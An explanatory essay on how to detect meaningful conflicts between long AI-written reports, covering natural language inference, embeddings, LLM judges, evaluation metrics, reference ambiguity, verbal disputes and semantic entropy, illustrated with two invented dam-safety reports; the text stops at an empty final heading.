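# Detecting Meaningful Disagreement Between Long AI-Written Answers, Proofs and Plans

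## Why two long answers are hard to compare

People now use large language models (LLMs), which are computer programs that generate text, to write research reports, mathematical proofs, plans and professional advice, often several pages long. Two models asked the same question seldom produce the same text, and a single model asked twice seldom does either. Most of the differences are harmless. For example, one answer may put its conclusion first, round a number or leave out a detail. A few are conflicts, where the two answers cannot both be right or a reader cannot follow the advice of both. Detecting meaningful disagreement means separating these conflicts from the other differences.

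Comparing long answers usually falls to an overseer, a person who must decide whether to rely on an AI-written answer but has no answer key and often has neither the time nor the training to check every line. Comparing two answers can at least suggest where an expert should look. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a software-migration project in which a wrong translation had already passed as correct, and engineers noticed it only because a second model, which they were trying out to save money, disagreed with the first.

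Commercial products already attempt this kind of comparison. Microsoft's Researcher, an AI agent that writes reports from web pages and workplace documents, has a mode called Council. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, explains that one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model each write a complete report. A further model then summarises where the two "meaningfully agree or diverge", including differences of magnitude, framing and interpretation. The user also keeps both full reports, according to Microsoft's help page. The blog post gives benchmark scores for a companion feature, but none for how accurately Council describes the divergences.

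### From letters to free text

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare because each one is a letter, so a computer can check whether two answers match without anyone having to interpret them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often pairs of models chose the same option, using stored answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions and from another 71 models to 14,042 questions. In the smaller group, when two models were both wrong, they had picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random choice would give one third.

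Researchers have kept comparing multiple-choice letters partly because they lacked an alternative. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap, but "had to limit to MCQ tasks" because the science of evaluating free text was still developing. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that free text is harder to evaluate because a correct answer can be paraphrased in too many ways to list, whereas a multiple-choice question has exactly one correct string.

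*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the multiple-choice options from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and had 18 models answer in their own words. Among the 11 models with results in both formats, mean accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The paper also counted how many of 79 questions every model got wrong. Multiple-choice answers give only one such count, but the count for written answers depended on how the paper combined the verdicts of five AI graders. It was 10 under the main rule, 19 if all five graders had to accept an answer, and 3 if one grader was enough.

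Those answers were also short. Chandak and colleagues offer some encouragement, because they found that models can check whether two answers match more easily than they can check whether one answer is right. On competition mathematics, a small model that was given the correct answer agreed almost perfectly with the true grades (0.97 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A model several hundred times larger, working without the correct answer, reached 0.72. Comparing two reports is similar to matching two answers, but neither report is known to be correct, as a reference answer is. Chandak and colleagues also kept only the science and general-knowledge questions that had a single correct answer, which removed more than half. A report of several pages has no single answer to match. It contains dozens of claims, meaning statements that can each be true or false by themselves, and usually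 some advice.

### Two invented reports on a dam

In this invented example, a town asks two models whether the dam above it is safe for the coming flood season and what the town should do.

> **Report A.** Contractors built the dam in 1958. Its spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past the wall, passes 400 cubic metres a second. The dam is safe. The town should keep the reservoir full until May.

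> **Report B.** Workers finished the dam in the late 1950s. The spillway passes 250 cubic metres a second. The east wall has cracked. The town should lower the reservoir in March.

The pair contains a rewording, an apparent contradiction, an omission and two opposing recommendations. A person can find all of them in a minute. It is harder to find them in two thirty-page reports on a subject the overseer does not know, using a method that also works on the next thousand pairs.

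### The basic tools

The oldest tool comes from logic. One text *entails* another when a reader who accepts the first must accept the second. Two texts *contradict* each other when a reader who accepts one must reject the other. If accepting the first requires neither accepting nor rejecting the second, the pair is *neutral*. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) turned these relations into training data. About 2,500 online workers were shown captions of photographs and asked to write new ones. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as definitely true, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as possibly true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as definitely false. Entailment can hold in only one direction, as it does between the first two captions, because animals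 outdoors need not be dogs.

The workers produced about 570,000 sentence pairs. A natural language inference (NLI) model learns from pairs like these to label any two texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that such models generally do as well as people on new pairs from the same collection, but it also cites an experiment in which one well-known model's accuracy dropped sharply on pairs of a different kind. Long reports are also different from the pairs in the collection by Bowman and colleagues, where the first sentence averaged 14 words and the second 8.

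A *text embedding* takes another route and turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers. As Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, explains, the embedding model places texts of similar meaning close together in a space of many dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two such lists u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

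Lists that point the same way score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. For example, with two numbers per list instead of several hundred, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96.

That is the score Frias (2026) obtained in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* for two opposite medical instructions. One began "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and the other replaced "Withhold" with "Administer". In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two almost identical sentences about research grants scored 0.96, and negating one of them raised the score to 0.98. Embeddings carry some information about meaning, but they respond strongly to shared words, and a statement shares most of its words with its denial. Baidya adds that what counts as "similar" depends on what the embedding model was trained to do.

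Neither cosine similarity nor natural language inference (NLI) gives much help when applied to whole answers. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 11,515 questions from Reddit and compared each answer with a summary of people's replies. Average cosine similarity was above 0.99 for every model, although the texts had few words in common. The paper concludes that the models preserved the meaning, which is hard to accept because an NLI model labelled 86% to 90% of the same pairs neutral. The similarity scores also barely differed between models, so they cannot show much about any of them. Length was not the main obstacle, since the prompt asked for answers of under 50 words.

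The most flexible tool is the *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted to compare or grade texts. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) includes a prompt for judging whether an answer has the same meaning as a reference answer. In the prompt's examples, "Mount Everest" matches "Everest", but "Pacific Ocean" does not match "Atlantic Ocean". The judge is also instructed to ignore expressions of doubt, so "I think it's Jupiter" matches "Jupiter". Ignoring doubt is sensible in a quiz, but in a report on a dam, "the wall may have cracked" and "the wall has cracked" could lead to different decisions. Whoever writes the prompt has to decide in advance whether that difference counts.

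Judges can also respond to things other than content. *Position bias* is a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the order, and *verbosity bias* is a tendency to favour the longer answer. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges pairs of answers in both orders. The least biased judge came within 0.2 percentage points of choosing the first and second answers equally often, and the most biased was 19 points off. In October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reported that position bias had almost disappeared from that year's LLM judges. The two papers disagree about verbosity bias, which may be because they measured it differently. The October paper counted verdicts that flipped after an answer was rewritten, and found the bias in all five of the 2026 LLM judges it tested. Norman and colleagues looked at the correlation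 between length and verdict, and found almost none in any of their 21 judges. Norman and colleagues were also asking which answer is better, and a judge could be good at deciding that but poor at telling whether two answers disagree, or the reverse.

Finally, an LLM's answers to the same question can vary because of *sampling*. The model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely choice. A user can therefore ask one model the same question ten times and see how much the answers differ. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) measures this variation by averaging, over all pairs of answers, either the share of content words that the two do not have in common or the distance between their embeddings. Ten rewordings of one answer can look very different on the first measure,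 which is why another measure, semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning before calculating how much they vary. Sampling also makes judges less consistent. Norman and colleagues cite experiments in which judges repeated their own verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) avoids comparing two texts. It runs a second model over the first model's answer and uses the second model's word probabilities as a sign of whether the answer is correct. The paper leaves long-form answers to future work and warns that one version of the score can penalise the phrasing of a correct answer.

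### Measuring how well a detector works

Suppose 100 pairs of answers include 20 conflicts, and a detector flags 25 pairs, 15 of them correctly. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 15/25, or 60%. Its *recall*, the share of the conflicts that it flags, is 15/20, or 75%. Flagging more pairs usually raises recall and lowers precision, so a detector can easily raise one figure by worsening the other.

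Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so someone has to choose a cut-off. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids that choice. It is the chance that a random positive case, here a conflict, scores above a random negative one. If two conflicts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless differences score 0.6 and 0.2, the conflict scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0 means the detector ranks every pairing backwards. When Frias tested whether embeddings could tell faithful rewordings from reversals that changed only a word or two, 13 of 18 tests gave exactly 0. With word overlap held equal, the two best embedding models scored between 0.79 and 0.90, though on only ten pairs of each kind per task.

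A detector with a good AUROC can still give an overseer many false alarms to read, because AUROC doesn't account for how rare conflicts are. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 differences are conflicts, and that a detector catches 9 of them but also flags 10% of the other 990. The overseer receives 108 flags, of which 99 are false, so precision is about 8%.

The last measure, *kappa*, concerns agreement between two raters, such as a judge and a human expert. Raw agreement flatters them, since two raters who almost always answer "no conflict" will agree most of the time without reading anything. Goel and colleagues give a similar case: two models that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, will both be right on 81% of questions by chance alone. Kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

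κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 90% of cases and chance would give 80%, kappa is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. The correction for chance matters most at the extremes. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) gives a kappa of 0 to a model that picks the same option for every question in every language, even though its raw agreement is 100%.

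On MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% raw agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48. Chance agreement, which kappa corrects for, probably explains only part of the drop. With two equally common labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure also excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa seems to include them.

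People do not always agree about contradiction either. Bowman and colleagues collected five labels for each of about 57,000 caption pairs, and all five matched for 58% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters after correcting for chance, was 0.77 for contradiction and 0.60 for neutral. The captions were single sentences about photographs, and everyone was told to assume that both sentences in a pair described the same picture.

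## What makes a difference a conflict

Two outputs conflict when they cannot both be right, or when nobody could follow both together. They must also answer the same question, and the statements that clash must have *shared reference*, which means that they concern the same thing, at the same time and under the same circumstances.

Let A be the set of claims in one report, B the set of claims in the other, and K the background facts that nobody disputes. Suppose A and B are each consistent with K. The reports conflict if no possible state of the world makes every claim in A, B and K true. Similarly, two sets of advice conflict if no course of action possible under K follows every recommendation in both. An overseer cannot tell from a conflict alone which report is wrong, and both may be. For example, if the dam's spillway passes 300 cubic metres a second, two reports that give 400 and 250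 for the same conditions conflict, and both are wrong.

Most of the differences between the two dam reports are not conflicts. A dam that contractors built in 1958 is a dam that workers finished in the late 1950s, so the dates differ only in detail. Report A does not mention the crack in the east wall, but leaving something out is not the same as denying it. The omission may still matter more to the town than any conflict does. (Whether "the dam is safe" amounts to a denial depends on what "safe" means, which is a problem of its own.)

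A difference in detail can be hard to recognise in a specialist subject. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, collected pairs of diagnoses for the same patient in which one names a broad syndrome and the other a specific germ that falls under it. Clinicians had marked both as correct. Yang and colleagues call these "granularity conflicts", but one doctor could accept both diagnoses, so they are not conflicts in the sense used here.

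Two reports can also answer different versions of the same question. If one answers "Is the dam safe?" for the coming flood season and the other answers it for the next fifty years, "yes" and "no" can both be right.

### Two boats and two oceans

In practice, shared reference is the most troublesome part of the definition. Bowman and colleagues illustrate it with the sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean". You can't tell from the wording whether these describe the same sinking, in which case they contradict each other, or two different ones, in which case they are neutral.

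Anyone building a training set for an NLI model has to decide, for all pairs alike, whether to assume that the two sentences describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues explain that both options have drawbacks. Contradictions arise only between sweeping, universal statements if the assumption isn't made. But if it is, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because no single event could be both. They made the assumption, which suits captions of a single photograph.

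A model trained on such captions gets little practice at noticing when two sentences are about different things. In one pair from the collection, the first sentence describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the second describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators labeled the pair a contradiction, which is correct if both sentences describe the same scene. If they came from two separate news reports, they would be unrelated.

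### What RefNLI measured

Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, tested how much this matters. They took claims from two fact-checking datasets, found Wikipedia passages for each claim by keyword search, and ran an existing NLI model on every pairing of a claim with a sentence. They kept only the pairs that the model labelled entailment or contradiction even though the sentence came from the wrong Wikipedia page and so probably had no bearing on the claim. They then labelled a random sample of 1,143 of these pairs by hand to create a benchmark called RefNLI.

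It has four labels instead of the usual three:

- **Neutral (905 pairs).** No reading of the sentence supports or refutes the claim. For example, the claim is that Wales has a region rich in coal, and the sentence reports deposits of rare-earth elements somewhere. Coal is not a rare-earth element, so it makes no difference where the deposits are.
- **Ambiguous (135 pairs).** The two may or may not concern the same thing, and the right label depends on which. The claim "Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001" meets a sentence about someone who made "his directorial debut" in 2009. If "he" is Khan, the sentence contradicts the claim.
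- **Contradiction (66 pairs).** The two probably concern the same thing, and the sentence makes the claim unlikely to be true.
- **Entailment (37 pairs).** The two probably concern the same thing, and the sentence fully supports the claim.

Three of the researchers independently labelled 102 of the claims and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.83, so people can apply the four labels fairly consistently.

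Chen and colleagues then trained a language model, T5-Large, on eleven different mixtures of five NLI datasets. Its precision on contradictions ranged from 6% to 22%, depending on the mixture. The version trained on all five datasets found 61 of the 66 real contradictions but flagged about 387 pairs, for a precision of 16%. (These counts follow from the published percentages, which add up only if the 135 ambiguous pairs are left out.) This version had a respectable AUROC of 0.91 for contradictions despite its 326 false alarms. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose model from 2023 given eight worked examples, had a higher precision, 37%, but found only 59% of the contradictions.

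The low precision partly reflects how Chen and colleagues chose the pairs. An NLI model had already flagged every pair, and nearly all the sentences came from pages about a different subject. Two reports on the same dam have much more in common, so a detector should raise fewer false alarms there. The same kind of error is still likely, because a model that has learned to treat two sentences as referring to the same thing will do so wherever the wording allows.

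Retraining helped only a little. Chen and colleagues removed training pairs whose two sentences shared few words, suspecting that annotators had called many of them contradictions only because of the one-scene assumption. Precision on contradictions rose from 16% to 20%, and recall fell from 92% to 85%.

People seldom mark contradictions when they compare whole documents. In *PROPSEGMENT* (Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues, 2022), trained raters compared single statements from a news article or encyclopedia page with another document on the same event or subject. Only 0.2% of their labels were "contradiction". The paper suggests that the raters often could not establish that both documents were referring to the same thing. Another likely reason is that articles on the same event mostly agree.

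The dam's two spillway figures pose the same problem as the two boats. If both describe the spillway with its gates fully open, at the same water level, the reports conflict. If A describes the gates open and B describes them shut, with water spilling over the top, both can be right and the town needs both numbers. We can't tell from the reports which case applies, so a detector with only three labels has to guess. The correct label is "ambiguous", and an overseer can act on it by asking each model what conditions its figure assumes.

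### Writing the circumstances into the claim

Another approach is to require the circumstances of every claim to be specified before comparing it with others. He and Liu (2026) do this in *Beyond Natural Language* with Lara, a computer language for recording research claims and the arguments for and against them. To record a claim that one method beats another, a user must specify both methods, the measure and the experimental setting. Under Lara's rules, "better" and "not better" are contrary only when all of these match.

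He and Liu worked through two examples about pruning, or removing parts of a neural network to make it smaller. In one, two papers tested a RoBERTa model on the same task and reached opposite conclusions about whether a method called APT is more accurate than one called CoFi. Lara lets each argument attack the other, and since neither has further support, it marks both claims "contested". In the other, one paper finds that a pruned network beats the full one and another finds that it does not. The first paper tested BERT on one group of tasks, and the second tested Llama on another. Lara records no attack, and both claims stay "justified".

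He and Liu add that "Declining to attack is not asserting agreement". In the second example, the program keeps an open question about the missing measurement, which is a test of both networks in one setting. For the dam, the equivalent is a request for both spillway figures with the gates open.

Lara's checker compares labels for settings by their form, not their meaning, so it would miss a real conflict if two people gave the same experiment different labels. Chen and colleagues found the opposite weakness in NLI models. For Lara, He and Liu wrote the encodings by hand, and they leave researchers to judge whether a label describes an experiment faithfully. A thirty-page report in ordinary prose has no such labels, so a person or another model would first have to supply them.

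### Why sources give different answers

Knowing why two answers differ is more useful than knowing only that they do. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted the reasons for differing into five types. To build their dataset, CONFLICTS, they ran 458 questions through Google Search, kept about nine results for each, and asked annotators how the results related to one another. Two annotators labelled each question separately and settled their differences before a third reviewed the label.

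| Type | Questions | Example | What it asks of a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | The *Titanic* sailed on "10th April 1912" or in "April 1912" | Take the answer as it stands |
| Complementary information | 115 | Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city | Combine the answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Sources differ on whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Weigh the views, without treating one as settled |
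| Outdated information | 62 | 35, 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage | Prefer the most recent source |
| Misinformation | 5 | A television season began on 4 April or on 30 May 2017 | Discard the wrong source |

The annotators separated complementary answers from conflicting ones by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all of them, which is an everyday version of the definition of conflict. For example, answers that place the world's biggest airport in Saudi Arabia (by land area) and in Atlanta (by passengers) are complementary, because the question didn't define "biggest".

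Cattan and colleagues count 297 of the 458 questions as conflicting, including the complementary ones. Without those, 182 remain, or about 40% of the 458. This share doesn't show how often sources conflict in general, because the questions were chosen as likely to produce disagreement. Cattan and colleagues found only five cases of misinformation, which they attribute to search engines keeping unreliable pages out of the top results. That count is a poor guide to AI-written reports, because nothing similar filters out the errors that a model makes up.

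Whether outdated information creates a conflict depends on how one reads the sources. "37 countries" may have been true when it was written, and "38 countries" true a year later. They do not conflict if each is read as a statement about its own date, but if both are read as answers to "How many countries recognise same-sex marriage?", asked today, at most one can be right. The second reading is usually right for comparing two reports, because a user asks an AI model about the present unless the question says otherwise. An overseer can then often settle the matter by looking up dates, without an expert.

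Short extracts make it harder to tell whether sources conflict. When Cattan and colleagues searched for when Toyota "first came", the search snippets gave several years, including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car. A detector that compares isolated sentences would have wrongly reported a conflict.

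Models have difficulty telling the types apart. The best model that Cattan and colleagues tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the right type for 65% of the questions. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, October 2026) repeated the test on 406 of the questions, and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70%. Letting it reason for longer did not help. The paper also tested specialised classifiers, which choose between fixed options without writing text. With the task split into yes-or-no questions, one classifier, Jev 1.13, labelled 89 of the 102 contested topics as complementary. It tended to answer "yes" when asked whether the differing answers could all be correct, even where the sources disagreed with each other.

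Cattan and colleagues found that telling models the correct type of disagreement raised the share of responses that handled it properly by about 24 percentage points on average. The gain was largest for contested topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash, allowed to reason first, handled 36% of those properly without being told the type and 88% when told. Its failures without the type were often due to giving only one side or leaning heavily towards it.

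### Conflicts that no two claims contain

So far each conflict has been between one claim and another. Some appear only when a reader puts several claims together. Suppose that the dam reports also included these sentences:

> **Report A.** The spillway can carry any flood on record.

> **Report B.** The spillway passes at most 250 cubic metres a second. The flood of 1974 peaked at 310.

Report A's claim is compatible with either the first or the second sentence of Report B alone, but not with both together. It can be true alongside the first if no recorded flood exceeded 250, and alongside the second if the spillway passes more than 310. A detector that compares claims two at a time would label every pair neutral and miss the conflict.

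Checking larger groups of claims is possible, but the number of groups grows quickly with their size. If each report makes 20 claims, there are 400 pairs with one claim from each report and 7,600 groups of three that draw on both. Some conflicts involve four or more claims, or depend on a background fact that neither report mentions.

Yang and colleagues included 787 *inferential conflicts* in ContextConflict, a dataset of 5,781 examples. Some are pairs of diagnoses in which one chain of reasoning goes wrong at an intermediate step. Others are logic problems to which the researchers added one or two statements that disrupt the original argument. Two people then worked out the correct answer to each altered problem. About a quarter of the inferential conflicts take at least two steps of reasoning to detect.

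The best of seven models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, gave the correct answer for 44% of them. The best scores were 62% for misinformation and 68% for conflicts about time. These models are from 2025, and current ones may do considerably better. The test is also harder than detection, because a model could detect the conflict and still fail to work out which conclusion was right. Yang and colleagues found signals of conflict in the internal activations of two smaller models, so a wrong answer does not show that a model missed the conflict.

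### Disputes about a word

Report A says that the dam is safe, and Report B says that its east wall has cracked. The reports conflict if "safe" means "in perfect repair", but they may not if it means "very unlikely to fail this year", because some cracks are harmless. Two reports could also match on every fact about the dam and still differ on whether to call it safe.

Philosophers call this a *verbal dispute*. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts with a story by William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, but whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind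 it and to its left.

Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when the two sides disagree about the meaning of some expression in it, and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. In his test, both sides restate their positions without the expression, then look for a new sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about the facts; otherwise, it was probably verbal. The new sentence may contain another word that the two sides understand differently, in which case they can bar that word too.

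In the dam example, the test requires restating both reports without the word "safe". Report A might become "the dam meets the national standard for a once-in-a-century flood", and Report B might become "the crack could widen in a larger flood than that". If each model accepts both sentences, they have no remaining disagreement about the dam itself. If Report A instead becomes "no flood this season will widen the crack" and Report B's model rejects that, the models disagree about the crack, which an engineer can inspect.

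The main objection to Chalmers's definition concerns the phrase "in virtue of". Perhaps people have no separate beliefs about what "go round" means. They simply judge whether this man goes round this squirrel, and any difference in meaning follows from those judgements. The disagreement about meaning would then be a result of the dispute, whereas the definition treats it as the source. Chalmers says he does not know whether the objection is correct. He falls back on the weaker claim that the dispute would disappear if the two sides agreed on the meaning of the word, and he accepts that this is not a perfect definition. The weaker claim seems to be enough for an overseer, who mainly wants to know whether there is anything left to check rather than where the dispute came from.

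The definition may also be too narrow. In *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, Vermeulen (2018) argues that accounts based on the meaning of the disputed sentence, including Chalmers's, miss some merely verbal disputes. If so, an overseer who relied on such an account would sometimes send an expert to settle a question about words.

There is also a risk of dismissing a dispute that matters. Chalmers points out that the meaning of a word can have serious consequences in law, contracts and politics, where it matters greatly whether people count an act as "torture". If the town's insurance covers only a "safe" dam, the models' dispute over that word has financial consequences, even if they agree about every crack. The barred-word test shows what kind of question remains, but somebody still has to decide whether it is important.

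Ordinary readers have verbal disputes when they label contradictions. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) studied pairs of sentences on which annotators had split. In one pair, the first sentence is a speaker's complaint that a place is not large enough and that about 40,000 people had squeezed in. The second is "It doesn't hold many people". Three of five annotators said that the first entailed the second, and two said that it contradicted it. They were applying "many" differently, not disputing the number, so barring the word would have ended the disagreement.

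### Hedges, probabilities and values

Hedged claims are a hard case for the definition. Taken strictly, "the wall may have cracked" means only that the writer cannot rule out a crack, so it is compatible with both "the wall has cracked" and "the wall has not cracked". It also suggests that the writer doesn't know which is true. Linguists call such a suggestion an *implicature*, and a writer can withdraw it without contradiction, as in "Some students came. In fact, all came." So a hedged claim and an unhedged one do not conflict about the wall. But the difference between them suggests that one model had better evidence than the other, or was more careful with the same evidence, and an overseer may want to know which.

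"The wall has certainly not cracked" is different, since it implies that the evidence rules out a crack. If both models saw the same inspection report, one of them has misjudged it. If only one of them saw the report, each may be right about what its own evidence shows. The evidence is therefore one of the circumstances that must match for a difference to count as a conflict.

People also disagree about how much a sentence implies. Jiang and de Marneffe give an example in which somebody says "It's absurd" and Sir James nods. Of 100 annotators, 63 said it followed that Sir James thinks it is absurd, and 35 said this was left open. A detector that uses the majority's reading will find conflicts that the 35 would not.

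Suppose Report A puts the chance of the dam failing this season at 2%, and Report B puts it at 10%. If both figures estimate the same quantity from the same evidence, they cannot both be right. Ranges of 1% to 5% and 4% to 12% would be compatible, because the true figure could be 4.5%. A season without a failure would be only weak evidence for Report A's 2% over Report B's 10%, because its probability is 0.98 under the first estimate and 0.90 under the second, a ratio of about 1.09.

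Whether the gap matters depends on the decision. Imagine that lowering the reservoir costs the town 1 million and removes the risk, while a failure would cost 20 million. Counting only money, lowering it is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 5%. Report A's 2% implies keeping the reservoir full, and Report B's 10% implies lowering it, so the town cannot act on both. Had the reports said 10% and 18%, they would have differed by just as many percentage points and recommended the same thing. (Conflicts between whole plans raise further problems, such as steps that work separately and fail together.)

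The definition fits value judgements least well. "A small risk of flooding is worth taking to keep the fields watered" and "No town should take that risk" are incompatible in Cattan and colleagues' sense, because no one person could accept both, but it is less clear that one of them has to be wrong. It makes sense to count them as a conflict and label it as one about values, so that nobody treats it as an engineering question.

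A single sentence often expresses both a fact and a value judgment, which makes the two easy to confuse. In another of Jiang and de Marneffe's pairs, the first sentence is that magnet schools "unfortunately" began to undo desegregation in Charlotte, and the second is that desegregation was ending "thanks to" those schools. Of 100 annotators, 81 said that the first sentence entailed the second, and 13 said that the two contradicted each other. The majority seem to have compared what happened, and the minority whether it was good. In the dam reports, an engineer could check how likely a flood is and how much water the fields need, but the town would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

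## Judging whether whole answers mean the same

The best-known methods for comparing free-text answers test whether two answers mean the same thing, and count them as disagreeing if they don't. This is easier than looking for conflicts directly, but it isn't quite the right test, because answers can differ in meaning without conflicting. The two reports' dates for the dam, 1958 and the late 1950s, are an example.

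Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, divide these methods into two parts. A *comparison operator* takes two answers to a question and gives a number for how far they express the same answer. An *aggregator* then turns the numbers for all the pairs into one score of disagreement. If s is the operator, F is the aggregator, and y₁ to y_N are N answers to a question x, the operator fills a table S with the entries

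S_ij = s(y_i, y_j | x)

and the score is U = F(S). With only two reports, the table contains a single comparison and the aggregator has nothing to add. The quality of the result then depends entirely on the operator.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Most current methods descend from Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*. They pointed out that a model may hesitate between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" without being unsure of anything that matters. Their remedy was to sort answers into *meaning clusters*, which are groups of answers that say the same thing, before measuring how much they vary. The procedure has five steps:

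1. Ask the model the same question several times, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. Put the first answer in a cluster of its own.
3. Take the next answer and compare it with one member of each existing cluster, testing whether each of the two entails the other.
4. If entailment holds in both directions, add the answer to that cluster. If no cluster matches, start a new one.
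5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until every answer has a cluster.

The entailment test has to run in both directions because "finished in 1958" entails "finished in the late 1950s", but the reverse doesn't hold. Kuhn and colleagues used an NLI model for the test and gave it the question along with each answer. The model needs the question because an answer like "Paris" isn't a claim on its own, so it can't entail anything.

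The aggregator is *semantic entropy*, which measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters:

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of cluster c, and the sum runs over all clusters. One way to get p(c) is to add up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the cluster. A simpler way is to use the share of sampled answers that fall in the cluster, which also works when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities.

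Suppose that the town asks a model ten times how much water the dam's spillway can pass. Seven answers say 250 cubic metres a second, two say 400, and one says 300. Then

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers in one cluster would score 0, and ten answers in ten clusters would score ln 10, or about 2.30. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, but falls to 0.33 if the two versions of "Paris" share a cluster.

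A sample of ten answers will miss some of the things a model might say. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the usual estimate from ten answers tends to be too low, compared with a score based on 100. They borrowed a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not seen. The correction uses the number of meanings that appear exactly once, since many one-off meanings suggest that others are missing. In the spillway example, one answer in ten is a one-off, so the sample probably covers about 90% of what the model would say. One of the formulas that McCabe and colleagues tested would raise the score from 0.80 to about 1.00.

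### Results on single sentences

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) made the method widely known with the experiments in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now several generations old, on questions from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and arithmetic. The models had to reply in one brief sentence, and the replies averaged 96 characters.

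For each question, Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers and calculated their semantic entropy, this time mostly using GPT-3.5 to judge entailment. They also took one answer at low temperature as the model's best attempt and had GPT-4 check it against a reference answer. High semantic entropy predicted that the best attempt was wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

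These figures measure how well disagreement predicts error. They don't show how well the method detects disagreement, which is harder to measure because someone has to label the answers by meaning. Even a perfect detector of disagreement would score below 1 on this test, because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

Farquhar and colleagues also report a case in which the method failed, a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the three sampled answers they print, two gave 1 October 1998 and one gave only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers into two clusters. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.64 nats, and the method flagged the model's answer as a probable error, although a reader would see no disagreement among the three. Naive entropy got this case right. Farquhar and colleagues comment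 that the exact day would matter for some questions, so the right clusters depend on what the person asking needs to know.

### The operator as the weak point

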